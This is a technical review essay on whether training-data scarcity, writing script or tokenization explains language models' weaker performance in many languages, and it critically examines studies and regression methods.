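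Arnett and Bergen conclude that unequal amounts of data caused most of the gap, but this is hard to explain through the token counts they report. Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same text, so an equal number of tokens would have given them only about 3% less content. Under the scaling law, that would barely change a model's error. The remaining difference in perplexity may also be real, even though the test could not distinguish it from chance. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), which re-examines this work, argues that counts of characters, words or tokens can't reliably measure how much information a model received, because grammar and tokenization affect all of them.

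Arnett and Bergen also found no significant correlation between token counts and perplexity across 63 languages (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence against the idea that cutting text into more tokens explains the gap, because perplexity is an average over tokens. When a tokenizer cuts a word into five pieces, the last pieces are often easy to guess from the first, which lowers the average even if the model has learned nothing more about the language.

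### Do languages with more tokens score worse?

Two studies of African languages looked for the whole effect, from token counts to exam scores, and reached opposite conclusions.

| | *The Token Tax* | Somide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | GPT-4o |
| Languages | 16 | 15, of which 14 use the Latin alphabet |
| Token measure | Tokens per word in the exam questions | Tokens per word in other translated text, relative to English |
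| Scores | Five exam subjects, analysed separately | Average of three benchmarks, including the same exam |
| Result | More tokens, lower scores | No significant relationship |

For each model and subject, *The Token Tax* fitted a straight line relating accuracy to the number of tokens per word. All 50 lines slope downwards. The steepest, for Llama 3.1 in microeconomics, drops 18.5 percentage points for each additional token per word, while the flattest is almost level. Tested individually, 24 of the slopes are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 50 tests, and 12 slopes remain significant after a correction for this.

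All 50 slopes are negative, but they are not independent findings, because the same languages appear in every regression and a language that takes many tokens in one tokenizer usually takes many in the others. Ten of the 12 slopes that remained significant after the correction come from Phi-4, Qwen 2.5, Pixtral and Aya, which are among the smaller models. None comes from GPT-4o, the one model that both studies tested. GPT-4o's correlations between tokens per word and accuracy range from −0.29 to −0.50 across the five subjects.

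Somide found a correlation of 0.04 for GPT-4o, but from only 15 languages. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.54. Most of the correlations in *The Token Tax* for the same model fall within that range, so the two results may not conflict. With 15 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.51 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

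The result also depends heavily on one language, Amharic. Its premium is 7.4, while the other 14 languages lie between 1.35 and 2.26, so it accounts for about nine tenths of the variation in premium. GPT-4o scores 59.3% in Amharic, close to its average of 59.5% over all 15 languages. An average score at such an extreme premium pulls the correlation towards zero, whatever the scores in the other languages. Without Amharic, the correlation is 0.21, which is also not significant.

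Amharic is still informative as a single case. In geography, the fitted line for GPT-4o in *The Token Tax* is:

accuracy = 0.952 − 0.151 × tokens per word

Amharic takes about nine tokens per word in this tokenizer, so the line would predict an accuracy of −40%. GPT-4o scored 57% across all subjects on the Amharic version of the exam. Any relationship that holds among languages with two or three tokens per word therefore does not extend to Ethiopic script. *The Token Tax* warns that its findings may not apply to other scripts.

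Wolof and Swahili both use the Latin alphabet and have nearly the same token premium, 1.52 and 1.54, but GPT-4o averages 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. Here too, something other than the number of tokens must account for most of the difference.

Somide thinks the amount of training text explains the gap, and suggests that Amharic does reasonably well because news and religious writing give it a fair amount. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much training text any language had. *The Token Tax* acknowledges that a high token count may simply be a sign of scarce data, since a language with little text tends to get few merges. Neither study has scores for N'Ko, the least familiar script in either.

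Somide also concludes that developers can switch to a tokenizer with lower premiums without worrying about accuracy. That doesn't follow, even if the correlation really is zero, because comparing Wolof with Swahili under one tokenizer can't show how accuracy in either language would change under another.

### What happens when only the tokenizer changes?

In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), Foroutan, Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer meant to treat languages equally. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the whole sample, which favours languages with a lot of text. The new method first finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for a set of translated sentences, then merges the most frequent pair in that language. This lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 means every language needs the same number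 of tokens and values closer to 1 mean greater inequality.

They then trained models with 3 billion parameters, using a hybrid tokenizer that learns half its merges the usual way and half the new way. Compared with ordinary byte-pair encoding, average scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, but most differences were small enough to be due to chance. Evening out token counts across languages therefore did little to improve performance.

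The test was mild, though, because a coefficient of 0.064 means the languages were already close to equal. No language started with a premium close to Amharic's under GPT-5. Many of the scores were also close to guessing. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95%, while random answers would score 25%.

In a much larger test, Meister and colleagues trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and evaluated them in 31 languages, which use 11 writing systems. In the main comparison, every model had about 1.27 billion parameters and trained on about 9.2 billion tokens from the same collection, so only the tokenizer differed. The tokenizers varied in their algorithm, how they divided text before merging, how they encoded characters and what text they were trained on. The main measure was bits per byte on a set of translated sentences, where lower is better.

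The choice of tokenizer affected results in all 31 languages, and by more than retraining a model from another random starting point did. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

To see which languages depend most on the tokenizer, the team calculated the standard deviation of each language's bits per byte across the 54 tokenizers. Languages with less training text had a larger standard deviation. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the languages on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.52. It was −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Some of this pattern may be noise, because results in languages with little text also vary more when only the random starting point changes.

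Every language had worse results when it was left out of the tokenizer's training sample. The team compared tokenizers trained on English alone, on the 6 languages with the most text, on 21 languages and on all 31. Exclusion hurt Chinese most, by 0.264 bits per byte, followed by Korean at 0.088. The effect tended to be larger for languages with less text, but that correlation (−0.33) was not significant without further adjustments.

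Two other factors contribute to the penalty. Tokenizers trained on fewer languages gave worse results on average across all 31 languages, including those they had not excluded. The models also trained on less text in the excluded languages, because those languages take more tokens, and the languages that lost the most text tended to have the largest penalties. The experiment therefore supports the simple causal chain, in which a poor tokenizer does harm by reducing the amount of training text, but it doesn't show how much harm remains when the amount of text is equal.

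Another analysis, by Meister and colleagues, addresses that question more directly by comparing properties of the tokenizers with the results within each language. Tokenizers that produced more tokens per word did worse, and so did those that more often split a single character between tokens. Both relationships remained after the team adjusted for how much text each model had trained on. Character splitting accounted for 21% of the variation within languages and tokens per word for 8%. This gives some support to the stronger form of the chain and suggests that split characters may matter more than the number of tokens. However, these are correlations, and the tokenizers differ in several ways at once. In Tamil, tokenizers that produced more tokens per word did better.

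### More vocabulary for languages with little text

If a high token count holds a language back, giving that language more of the tokenizer's vocabulary should help. Meister and colleagues tried this by changing how much text in each language they trained the tokenizer on, while keeping the model's training mixture the same.

They first gave 30 languages equal weight and kept English fixed. For each of the five tokenizer designs they tested, results got worse on average for the 15 languages that originally had the smallest weights.

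They then reversed the weights, so that Tamil went from the lowest weight to the highest. Tamil now needed only 38% as many tokens per word as before. If using more tokens makes models do worse, Tamil should have improved, but its bits per byte rose by 0.267, the largest deterioration of any language. The team extended the training to keep the total amount of text about the same, and Tamil's share rose slightly, so the model had not trained on less Tamil text. In general, the less training text a language had, the more it worsened. Two random reshufflings of the same weights showed no significant pattern of this kind.

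These models went through their training mixture two to three times. The team repeated the comparison on a larger mixture with no repeated documents:

| Language | Change in bits per byte, repeated text | Change, no repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | about 0 |
| Korean | +0.047 | about 0 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

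Without repetition, about half of the damage in Tamil disappeared, and languages with little text no longer did worse than the rest.

One possible reason is that a larger share of the vocabulary gives a language longer and more specialised tokens. Each of them appears in fewer contexts, and when those contexts recur, the model may memorise them instead of learning how the token is used. This explains only part of the rise at best. The team found that the rarest Tamil tokens could account for at most 14% of it. Even tokens that were identical in both vocabularies, and about equally frequent in training, became harder to predict in Tamil.

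A related experiment used tokenizers trained on many more languages. In 183 languages absent from the model's own training, these tokenizers worsened results by an average of 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte. Vocabulary entries for a language help little if the model has almost no text from which to learn what they mean.

So the number of tokens is a poor target in itself. A language needs some room in the vocabulary, but how much it can use depends on how much text the model trains on, so the tokenizer's effect depends on the amount of data. All these experiments used one model design and one vocabulary size of about 128,000, so the balance may be different for larger models trained on more text.

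### Is it the script or the amount of text?

Meister and colleagues also examined whether a language's sensitivity to the tokenizer comes from its writing system or from how much training text it has. With each of the 31 languages treated as one observation, whether a language uses a non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation in spread, and the logarithm of its share of the training data explained 8%.

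Neither result is stable, so the two together don't clearly favour script. When the team added a variable for languages written without spaces, that variable was significant and non-Latin script no longer was. When they instead left out Chinese, Japanese and Thai, three of the 31 languages, the share of training data became significant.

The sample has few languages that help separate the effect of script from that of training data. The five languages with the smallest weights in the training mixture are Tamil, Bengali, Hebrew, Hindi and Catalan, and only Catalan uses the Latin alphabet. "Non-Latin" is also a rough substitute for "unfamiliar", since it groups Tamil, which has 0.07% of the training data, with Russian, which has 18%. Russian had the smallest spread of all 31 languages relative to its average bits per byte, which suggests that a non-Latin script does not by itself make a language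 sensitive to the tokenizer.

Even a stable result would not explain the performance gap, because the spread measures how much the results in a language change from one tokenizer to another, not how good they are. The spread would be small for a language in which a model did badly with all 54 tokenizers, and large for one in which it did well with most of them and very badly with a few. The 17% is therefore a share of the differences in sensitivity to the tokenizer, and does not measure how much of the gap between English and Tamil is due to script.

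The same data can't easily be used to study performance itself. Language accounts for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, and the tokenizer accounts for the rest. But bits per byte depends on how many bytes a language's script needs for a sentence, so much of that 99.4% may reflect the unit of measurement.

### Can a tokenizer's properties predict performance?

If token counts were a main cause of poor performance, they should help predict which models do well. Meister and colleagues measured nine properties of each tokenizer separately in each language, including tokens per word and the variety of tokens used. From these, they could tell which of two tokenizers would give lower average bits per byte, meaning better text prediction, in 89% of cases. However, all the models had the same design and training mixture, and better text prediction doesn't guarantee more correct answers. On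 one general-knowledge test, scores were unrelated to average bits per byte.

In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) looked for relationships that hold more widely. They compared 29 tokenizer measures with the scores of 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. The models came from three collections, each designed to vary the tokenizer and keep most other things the same.

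The tokenizer clearly mattered. Among 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer, average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. But no measure of the tokenizers reliably showed which were better. The strongest overall correlation with scores was 0.27, for the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space. Beyond what model size explained, no measure explained more than 1.5% of the variation in scores. Almost every measure had a moderate positive correlation with scores on at least one task and a moderate negative correlation on another, and combining two measures hardly helped.

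Lopardo and colleagues trained separate models for English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese, with vocabularies from about 8,000 to 115,000 entries. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text. The team scaled the amount of training text by each language's byte premium. Across the five languages, models with larger vocabularies did not score significantly better (p = 0.21). Only English improved significantly, and its larger vocabularies also made the models considerably bigger.

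These are small models, and many of them did little better than guessing on several benchmarks. When the team left those benchmarks out, the results were much the same.

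## Can comparisons across many languages tell the two factors apart?

Training the same model many times with different tokenizers takes a lot of computation, and the models in such experiments are small. A method that needs less computation is to test finished models in as many languages as possible and see which features of a language go with high scores. Researchers usually do this with regression, a group of statistical methods that predict a score from several features at once and estimate how much each one adds when the others stay the same. Regression could in principle separate the effect of training data from that of script, if the sample has enough languages with a lot of data but an unfamiliar script, or the reverse.

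### Seen and unseen languages

In *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) tested six models on SIB-200, in which a model assigns a sentence to one of seven topics, such as sports or health. The test covers 204 languages and 29 scripts. The models were mBERT, XLM-R, GPT-3.5, BLOOM, XGLM and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. All are now old, but researchers know each language's share of the pretraining text for every one except GPT-3.5, which is an advantage over current models.

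The team used four features of each language: its share of the pretraining text, a general 0-to-5 rating of its digital resources, its family and its script. They fitted decision trees, which split the languages into two groups by the yes-or-no question that best separates high scores from low ones, then split each group again. For the smallest BLOOM model, the question that best separated the languages it had trained on was whether the resource rating exceeded 2.5. The 15 languages rated above 2.5 averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.379, and the other 29 averaged 0.174.

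For each of the 31 combinations of model and test set-up, the team fitted one tree to all the languages, one to the seen languages and one to the unseen languages. The table shows how often each feature came first.

| Languages in the tree | Share of pretraining text | Resource rating | Script | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seen | 22 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Unseen | does not apply | 0 | 23 | 8 |

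The trees for all languages usually split them at a share of the training data below 0.2%, and sometimes at exactly zero. So these trees mostly separate languages the model trained on from languages it didn't, and provide little evidence about the value of more text.

The result for unseen languages is consistent with the idea that exposure to a script helps, but it doesn't show that script matters more than data, because all of these languages have the same share of the training data, zero. It also doesn't clearly separate the effect of script from that of relatedness. For several models, the best predictor was whether a language uses Devanagari, and the Devanagari languages in SIB-200, such as Bhojpuri and Maithili, are all related to Hindi, which both BLOOM and XGLM were trained on.

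A decision tree also shows which factor separates the languages best, but not by how much. If data and script separate them almost equally well, the tree still splits first on whichever does slightly better. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal found that the two groups at each first split always differed significantly, but the tree had selected each split because it made the groups differ.

### Shared tokens and shared countries

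A follow-up, *Beyond Data Quantity* (Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel, 2024), used twelve features and added a second task, translation into English. It tried ten regression methods across 14 versions of BLOOM, BLOOMZ and XGLM. Simple linear methods predicted scores poorly, while methods that combine many decision trees predicted between 55% and 95% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and task.

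The team calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, to see which features these predictions relied on. Suppose a prediction rises by 10 points when the regression has only a language's data share, by 8 when it has only the script, and by 12 when it has both. Data adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7. The value for script, calculated the same way, is 5. SHAP values measure how a regression uses its inputs, so a feature can have a high value without affecting a language model.

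Model size had the most influence in six of the twelve analyses, and the language's share of pretraining text had the most in three. Token similarity, the overlap between the sets of tokens that two languages use, had the most in the other three. Country similarity, the overlap between the countries where two languages are spoken, was often among the four most influential factors. Script and language family had little influence.

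Script may still matter despite its low value. As Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues point out, languages with a common script share more tokens, so script adds little to a regression that already includes token similarity. Token similarity may itself reflect something else, such as how closely two languages are related. In the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, similarity in grammar explained more of the benefit from added languages than overlap in vocabulary did, at all three model sizes. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026), which compares how models represent languages internally, has examples of the influence of both script and relatedness. Slavic languages in Cyrillic form a separate group from those in the Latin alphabet, but Hindi and Urdu are grouped together despite their different scripts.

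The high accuracy of some of these regressions may also be misleading. The team held back a fifth of the results to check the predictions. If they chose that fifth at random, most of its languages also appeared in the other four fifths, paired with a different size of the same model. Token similarity enters the regression as ten coordinates, which are enough to identify a language. The regression could then have predicted a held-back score by roughly repeating the same language's score from another model size. So the small errors are weak support for the team's conclusion that they left out no important feature.

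### What newer models add

Later studies test stronger models, but they have to use indirect measures of training data. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 simple questions in 12 languages. A typical item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers got at least 94% right in every language. The models did best in Romance languages such as Spanish (91% to 94%) and Italian, and worst in Greek (63% to 72%) and Japanese (51% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%). English was not the best language for any of the models.

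Their regression uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training data. Among languages with non-Latin scripts, models scored much higher on those with more speakers (coefficients of 0.5 to 0.6). Among Latin-script languages, the number of speakers made little difference or went with lower scores (−0.25 to 0.08). Moskvina and colleagues conclude that languages with non-Latin scripts need substantially more data to reach the same accuracy. This conclusion would be important if it held up, because it is close to the claim that good representation reduces the need for data.

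The evidence is thin, though. Only five of the 12 languages use a non-Latin script, and the regression estimates five effects from those 12 languages. The tiny margins of error come from treating about 60,000 answers per model as separate evidence, but repeated tests in the same language don't add more languages to the comparison. Japanese also fits the conclusion badly, since it has a great deal of text. Its scores are far lower than they would be with the modest deficit that a careful version of the orthographic explanation predicts, and Chinese, which shares many of its characters, scored 73% to 89%. All 40 items follow one sentence pattern, so a model that mishandles that pattern in Japanese will fail on all of them.

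*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages, 2,660, and tests models on facts about their grammar, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's location or family. But a model can learn such facts from an English textbook without being able to read the language. Even GPT-4o, the best model in the study, answered only 37% of the questions correctly, and always choosing the most common answer to each question would have done at least as well.

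The most useful recent results come from *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), which tested six families of open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, in 101 languages. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one verb or participle form, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows average scores for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text Common Crawl has in each.

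| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Accuracy after pretraining | Accuracy after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the amount of text. The main analysis doesn't compare scripts, but the results for individual languages allow a rough comparison. In the group with 1 to 100 billion tokens, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 99.4% in Armenian, 99.2% in Greek and 99.0% in Hindi after pretraining, compared with 97.6% in Portuguese, 97.5% in Icelandic and 97.4% in Finnish. Hebrew was lower, at 91.8%. Almost no other languages use the Armenian or Greek scripts, so models seem to do well on this task in a language with enough text of its own, even if few others share its script.

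The Amharic results are more surprising. Although Amharic is in the third group, the largest Gemma 3 model got 98.2% of its pairs right, against a group average of 86.6%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 99.1%, against a group average of 82.9%, even though its tokenizer uses about nine times as many tokens per word in Ethiopic script as in English. These scores don't show that the models know Amharic as well as English. Amharic has only 112 pairs, the pairs in different languages are not translations of one another, and the group average includes Sanskrit and Old French. Verb agreement is also a small part of knowing a language. Still, an unfamiliar script and very long token sequences did not prevent these models from learning Amharic verb agreement.

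Greek was among the worst languages in Moskvina and colleagues' study and among the best here. Both the models and the tasks differ, and in a regression on a single task, a weakness in one construction can easily look like an effect of script. The effect of script may also be larger for knowledge than for grammar. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) uses a regression to estimate that a shared script gives an advantage of 12 to 13 percentage points on factual questions.

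### What causes what

A regression estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant, so the result depends on which others the researcher includes. Choosing them well requires a picture of what causes what. For languages, it looks roughly like this:

- History and wealth affect how much text a language has online, and history also affects its script. Missionaries and colonial governments introduced the Latin alphabet for many African languages, for example.
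- The amount of text affects performance directly, and also affects how many merges the tokenizer learns for the language.
- The script affects how many bytes a text takes, how many tokens those bytes become, and which other languages can share the tokens.
- The tokens affect performance, both through what they share with other languages and through how much content fits into the training budget.

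History and wealth can affect both which writing system a language uses and how well models score in it, so leaving out these common causes can create a false effect. For example, if the languages of rich countries have better-translated exams and also tend to use the Latin alphabet, a regression that omits wealth would show an advantage for the Latin alphabet even if the alphabet itself had no effect. The influence of country similarity in the follow-up study may partly reflect such common causes.

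An unfamiliar script can lower performance partly because words written in it take more tokens, so a regression that controls for tokens per word leaves out part of script's effect. Suppose an unfamiliar script lowers a language's score by 10 points, 6 of them because its words take more tokens and 4 because its names don't match those in English text. A regression that includes tokens per word compares languages with equally long token sequences, so it will estimate the effect of script at 4 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that script hardly matters. A regression without tokens per word will estimate the full 10 points, if it handles everything else correctly.

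Including tokens in a regression also removes part of the effect of data, because languages with little text get few tokenizer merges, as *The Token Tax* acknowledges. So a regression on data, script and tokens can't rank them as separate causes, since part of the effect it attributes to tokens is due to script and part to data.

### When the two factors vary together

Even with the right features, a regression needs languages in which data and script differ. Suppose the correlation between the logarithm of a language's amount of text and its use of the Latin alphabet is 0.8, an invented figure. Compared with a sample in which the two are unrelated, the variance of each estimated effect is larger by a factor of:

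1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 1 / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 1.7. If the Latin alphabet had an estimated advantage of 8 points with a standard error of 3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 14 points. With a standard error of 5, it would run from about −2 to 18, and the researcher could no longer tell whether the alphabet helps.

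Statisticians call this problem collinearity. More languages would help, but it would take about 280 to give the precision that 100 would give if the two factors were uncorrelated, and few tests cover even 200. When the estimate for data is too high, the estimate for script is usually too low. The regression may therefore predict scores well from both factors together, while how much it attributes to each depends on a few unusual languages. In Meister and colleagues' comparison, script's lead over data depended on three of the 31 languages.

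### When nobody knows how much text there was

Collinearity makes estimates uncertain, but measuring data badly makes them wrong. Keep the correlation of 0.8, and suppose that only data matters: each standard deviation of log data adds 10 points, and script adds nothing. If the researcher measures data with random error, a regression will on average give these results:

| Correlation between measured and true log data | Estimated effect of data | Estimated effect of Latin script |
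|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

Both effects are in points per standard deviation. With a poor measure of data, script appears to matter more than three times as much as data, even though it has no effect. This happens because a language's script is related to the true amount of text in ways the measure missed. Testing more languages makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

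A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, if slightly high. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal compared the general resource rating, a common substitute for training data, with each language's real share of that data. The correlation was 0.52 for mBERT, 0.48 for XLM-R, 0.37 for BLOOM, 0.31 for XGLM and 0.18 for GPT-3. Speaker numbers are probably a worse substitute, since population had almost no influence on the predicted scores in the follow-up study. The finding that non-Latin scripts need more data relies on speaker numbers, so this is a serious problem for it.

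Conversely, a regression that measures training data well but records a writing system's familiarity only as "Latin or not" will attribute some of the effect of familiarity to data.

For current models, researchers must use substitutes for the actual training data. Chen and Jumelet used Common Crawl because none of the developers of the six model families they studied has released the training data. They warn that a model's real exposure to a language may differ substantially from what the language's group suggests.

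Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) faced the same obstacle in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write texts in Hausa, which has 80 to 100 million speakers in West Africa, and in Fongbe, which has about two million in Benin. A language-identification program recognised all of GPT-4o mini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe. Per request, GPT-4o mini produced 6 times as many usable words as Gemini in Hausa and 41 times as many in Fongbe.

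Adjovi and colleagues think training data is the most plausible reason for both gaps, but they call this hypothesis "untestable with current information" because OpenAI and Google don't disclose how much text they use in each language. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so the gap between them can't come from a difference in script. Fongbe's written form could still be less familiar, since its spelling requires tone marks. The gap between the models could also come from the team's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Unless they switched off Gemini's reasoning, that limit included the hidden text it generates before answering.

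### Differences in grammar

The effects of other language features, such as morphology (the way a language builds its words), can be mistaken for the effects of data or script. Arnett and Bergen found a gap between agglutinative and fusional languages that remained after they adjusted for language family and amount of training text. It stopped being significant only in the Goldfish models, whose training text was scaled by the byte premium. If that scaling removed the gap, the apparent effect of grammar was largely an effect of measuring data in the wrong units.

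Morphology and script are hard to separate. Arnett and Bergen note that languages with rich morphology more often use non-Latin scripts, and that all the fusional languages in one of their samples are Indo-European. In a regression that includes script but not morphology, an effect of long words may therefore appear to be an effect of script, and the reverse can happen if the regression includes morphology but not script.

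*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* disputes that the scaling removed the gap. Goldfish also differs from the earlier models in its vocabulary, which grew from 32,000 to 50,000 entries, and in its tokenizers' training text, model sizes and set of languages. Any of these changes could have reduced the gap. The remaining difference may also be real, since a gap this large would appear only about once in 13 repetitions if the two groups were equal. For a cleaner test, the paper proposes training two models in the same language with the same tokenizer, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium, and repeating this for many languages.

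### Answer formats and translated questions

Some of the gap between languages comes from the tests. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, gave ten open models the same eight benchmarks in English and Bengali. They scored each answer twice, first by exact matching, which accepts a right answer only in the required format, and then with another language model as a judge, which accepts a right answer in any wording. The table shows three of the larger models.

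| Model | English lead, exact matching | English lead, judge | Answers in the wrong format, English | Answers in the wrong format, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 points | 10 points | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30 points | 9 points | 1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −18 points | 6 points | 49% | 20% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores far higher in Bengali than in English under exact matching, but only because it failed to follow the required format more often in English. Qwen's gap shrinks by more than two thirds when the judge scores the answers instead. A regression on exact-match scores would attribute these differences to whatever features it included, such as training data or script.

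Averaged over all ten models, however, the gap was 18 points by exact matching and 17 by the judge. Format badly distorts individual models' scores but doesn't explain the overall gap. Bhowmik and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between token counts and scores, and token counts can't fully explain the gap. The Llama models all use the same tokenizer, which needs about eight tokens per Bengali word, yet their gap falls from 30 points at 3 billion parameters to about 10 at 70 billion.

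Translation is a harder problem, because GPT-4o mini translated the Bengali questions and nobody checked them one by one. Bhowmik and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are fair because errors affect all the models equally. But the errors are only in the Bengali questions, so they widen the gap with English. If translation ruins 10% of a set of four-choice questions, a model that would have scored 80% would average 74.5%, because it has to guess on the ruined ones. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the gap was close to 21 points for most of the models. The team suggests that this consistency reflects something about the two languages, but faulty questions would also produce a similar gap across models.

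Machine translation is usually worse in languages with little text, so mistranslated test questions can look like an effect of scarce training data. Even when translations are correct, the choice between them can affect the comparison. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* gives the example of a Spanish question about whether someone can play chess, which has both a longer and a shorter natural translation into English. The model may seem better at predicting Spanish or English depending on which translation the researcher picks.

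### What happens after pretraining

Regressions on finished chatbots also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Chen and Jumelet compared each model before and after post-training. Average accuracy on the sentence pairs fell from 85.6% to 76.1% in the largest Gemma 4 model, but by only one point in the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

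Losses from post-training were greatest in languages with little text. Of the pairs that Gemma 4 had got right before post-training, it afterwards got 8% wrong in the languages with the most text and 25% wrong in those with the least. This is partly because the model was already less sure of its answers in small languages. But even for pairs on which it had been equally sure, the odds of a loss were at least twice as high in the smallest languages, in all six families. Post-training uses mostly text in large languages, so in a regression on the finished model, the estimated effect of scarce pretraining text may include damage from post-training. Some of the loss may also come from the test, because the team scored the finished models in their chat format and the earlier versions on plain text.

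Scores also depend on how researchers test a model. When asked directly which of two sentences was grammatical, the finished Llama 3.1 model averaged 57%, but it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 79% of the time. Chen and Jumelet interpret this difference as grammatical knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. The difference was clearest in languages with a lot of text, because the model had little such knowledge to express in the smallest ones. Asking directly can therefore make the gap between large and small languages look smaller than it is. Gemma 4 did better when asked directly (82%) than by its probabilities (76%), so no single correction would work for every model.

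Adding a short introduction in the language being tested raised the finished models' average from 78.3% to 80.6%, with the largest gains in small languages. Some knowledge that seems to be missing in these languages is present, but the usual test doesn't bring it out.

### Are the gaps a matter of design?

In their survey of this literature, Shani and colleagues attribute the gaps between languages mainly to three things that developers control: languages competing for the same parameters, tokenizers and encodings that break up words or lengthen text, and unequal amounts of training data. They conclude that the gaps rarely arise because some languages are inherently harder for models to learn. The main evidence is that gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how they split, encode and sample text. For example, tokenizers that split words at the boundaries between meaningful parts reduce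 the disadvantage of languages with rich morphology.

The case against some languages being inherently harder to model is fairly strong. The Goldfish models come close to a direct test, and their average perplexities for agglutinative and fusional languages differed by only about 8%. Given the objections to that comparison, some inherent difference may remain, but the comparison gives no sign of a difference large enough to explain why models do so much worse in some languages.

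The evidence that tokenizer design causes the gap is weaker. If poor tokenization caused much of the gap, better tokenizers should close much of it. But scores hardly changed when Foroutan and colleagues evened out token counts, and Tamil results got worse when Meister and colleagues gave the language more of the vocabulary. Both experiments used small models, and neither started with a language as badly served as N'Ko, but they don't support a general claim that redesigning tokenizers would remove the gap.

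The survey also counts unequal exposure to data as a design choice, which is only partly true. A developer can decide to give Hindi a larger share of the training text, but most of the text a developer would need for Fongbe doesn't exist, and repeating the existing text soon stops helping.

Scarce data and an unfamiliar written form both fall on the design side of the survey's division, so its conclusion, even if correct, can't be used to tell which matters more. Comparing more languages won't settle this either while data and script vary together and developers keep secret how much of their training data is in each language. A better comparison would keep the language the same and change only the script.

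## What happens when one language is written in two scripts?

Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. Researchers can therefore give a model the same question in two scripts and compare the scores, while the grammar, the subject and the total amount of text in the language stay the same.

Comparing two scripts for one language keeps the language the same and changes the script. If only the total amount of text in a language mattered, a model would do equally well in both scripts. If script exposure mattered most, the model would nearly always do better in Latin letters, because models train on more Latin-script text than any other kind. If written-form exposure mattered most, the model would do better in whichever script has more text in that language.

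The amount of text also differs between scripts, often enormously, so a gap in scores doesn't show that one script is inherently harder for a model. It does help show which kind of exposure goes with better scores.

### Turkic languages in two alphabets

*TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) collected 38,139 school-level questions in eight Turkic languages, mostly from university entrance exams. For four of the languages, it used automatic transliteration to produce the same questions in a second script. The table compares three models' scores with the number of words in FineWeb2, the large web collection, which stands in for the models' undisclosed training data.

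| Language and script | Words in FineWeb2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh, Cyrillic | 1,837 million | 82.7% | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Kazakh, Latin | 0 | 78.0% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| Crimean Tatar, Latin | 21.4 million | 80.0% | 61.8% | 49.8% |
| Crimean Tatar, Cyrillic | 1.9 million | 66.1% | 47.6% | 43.5% |
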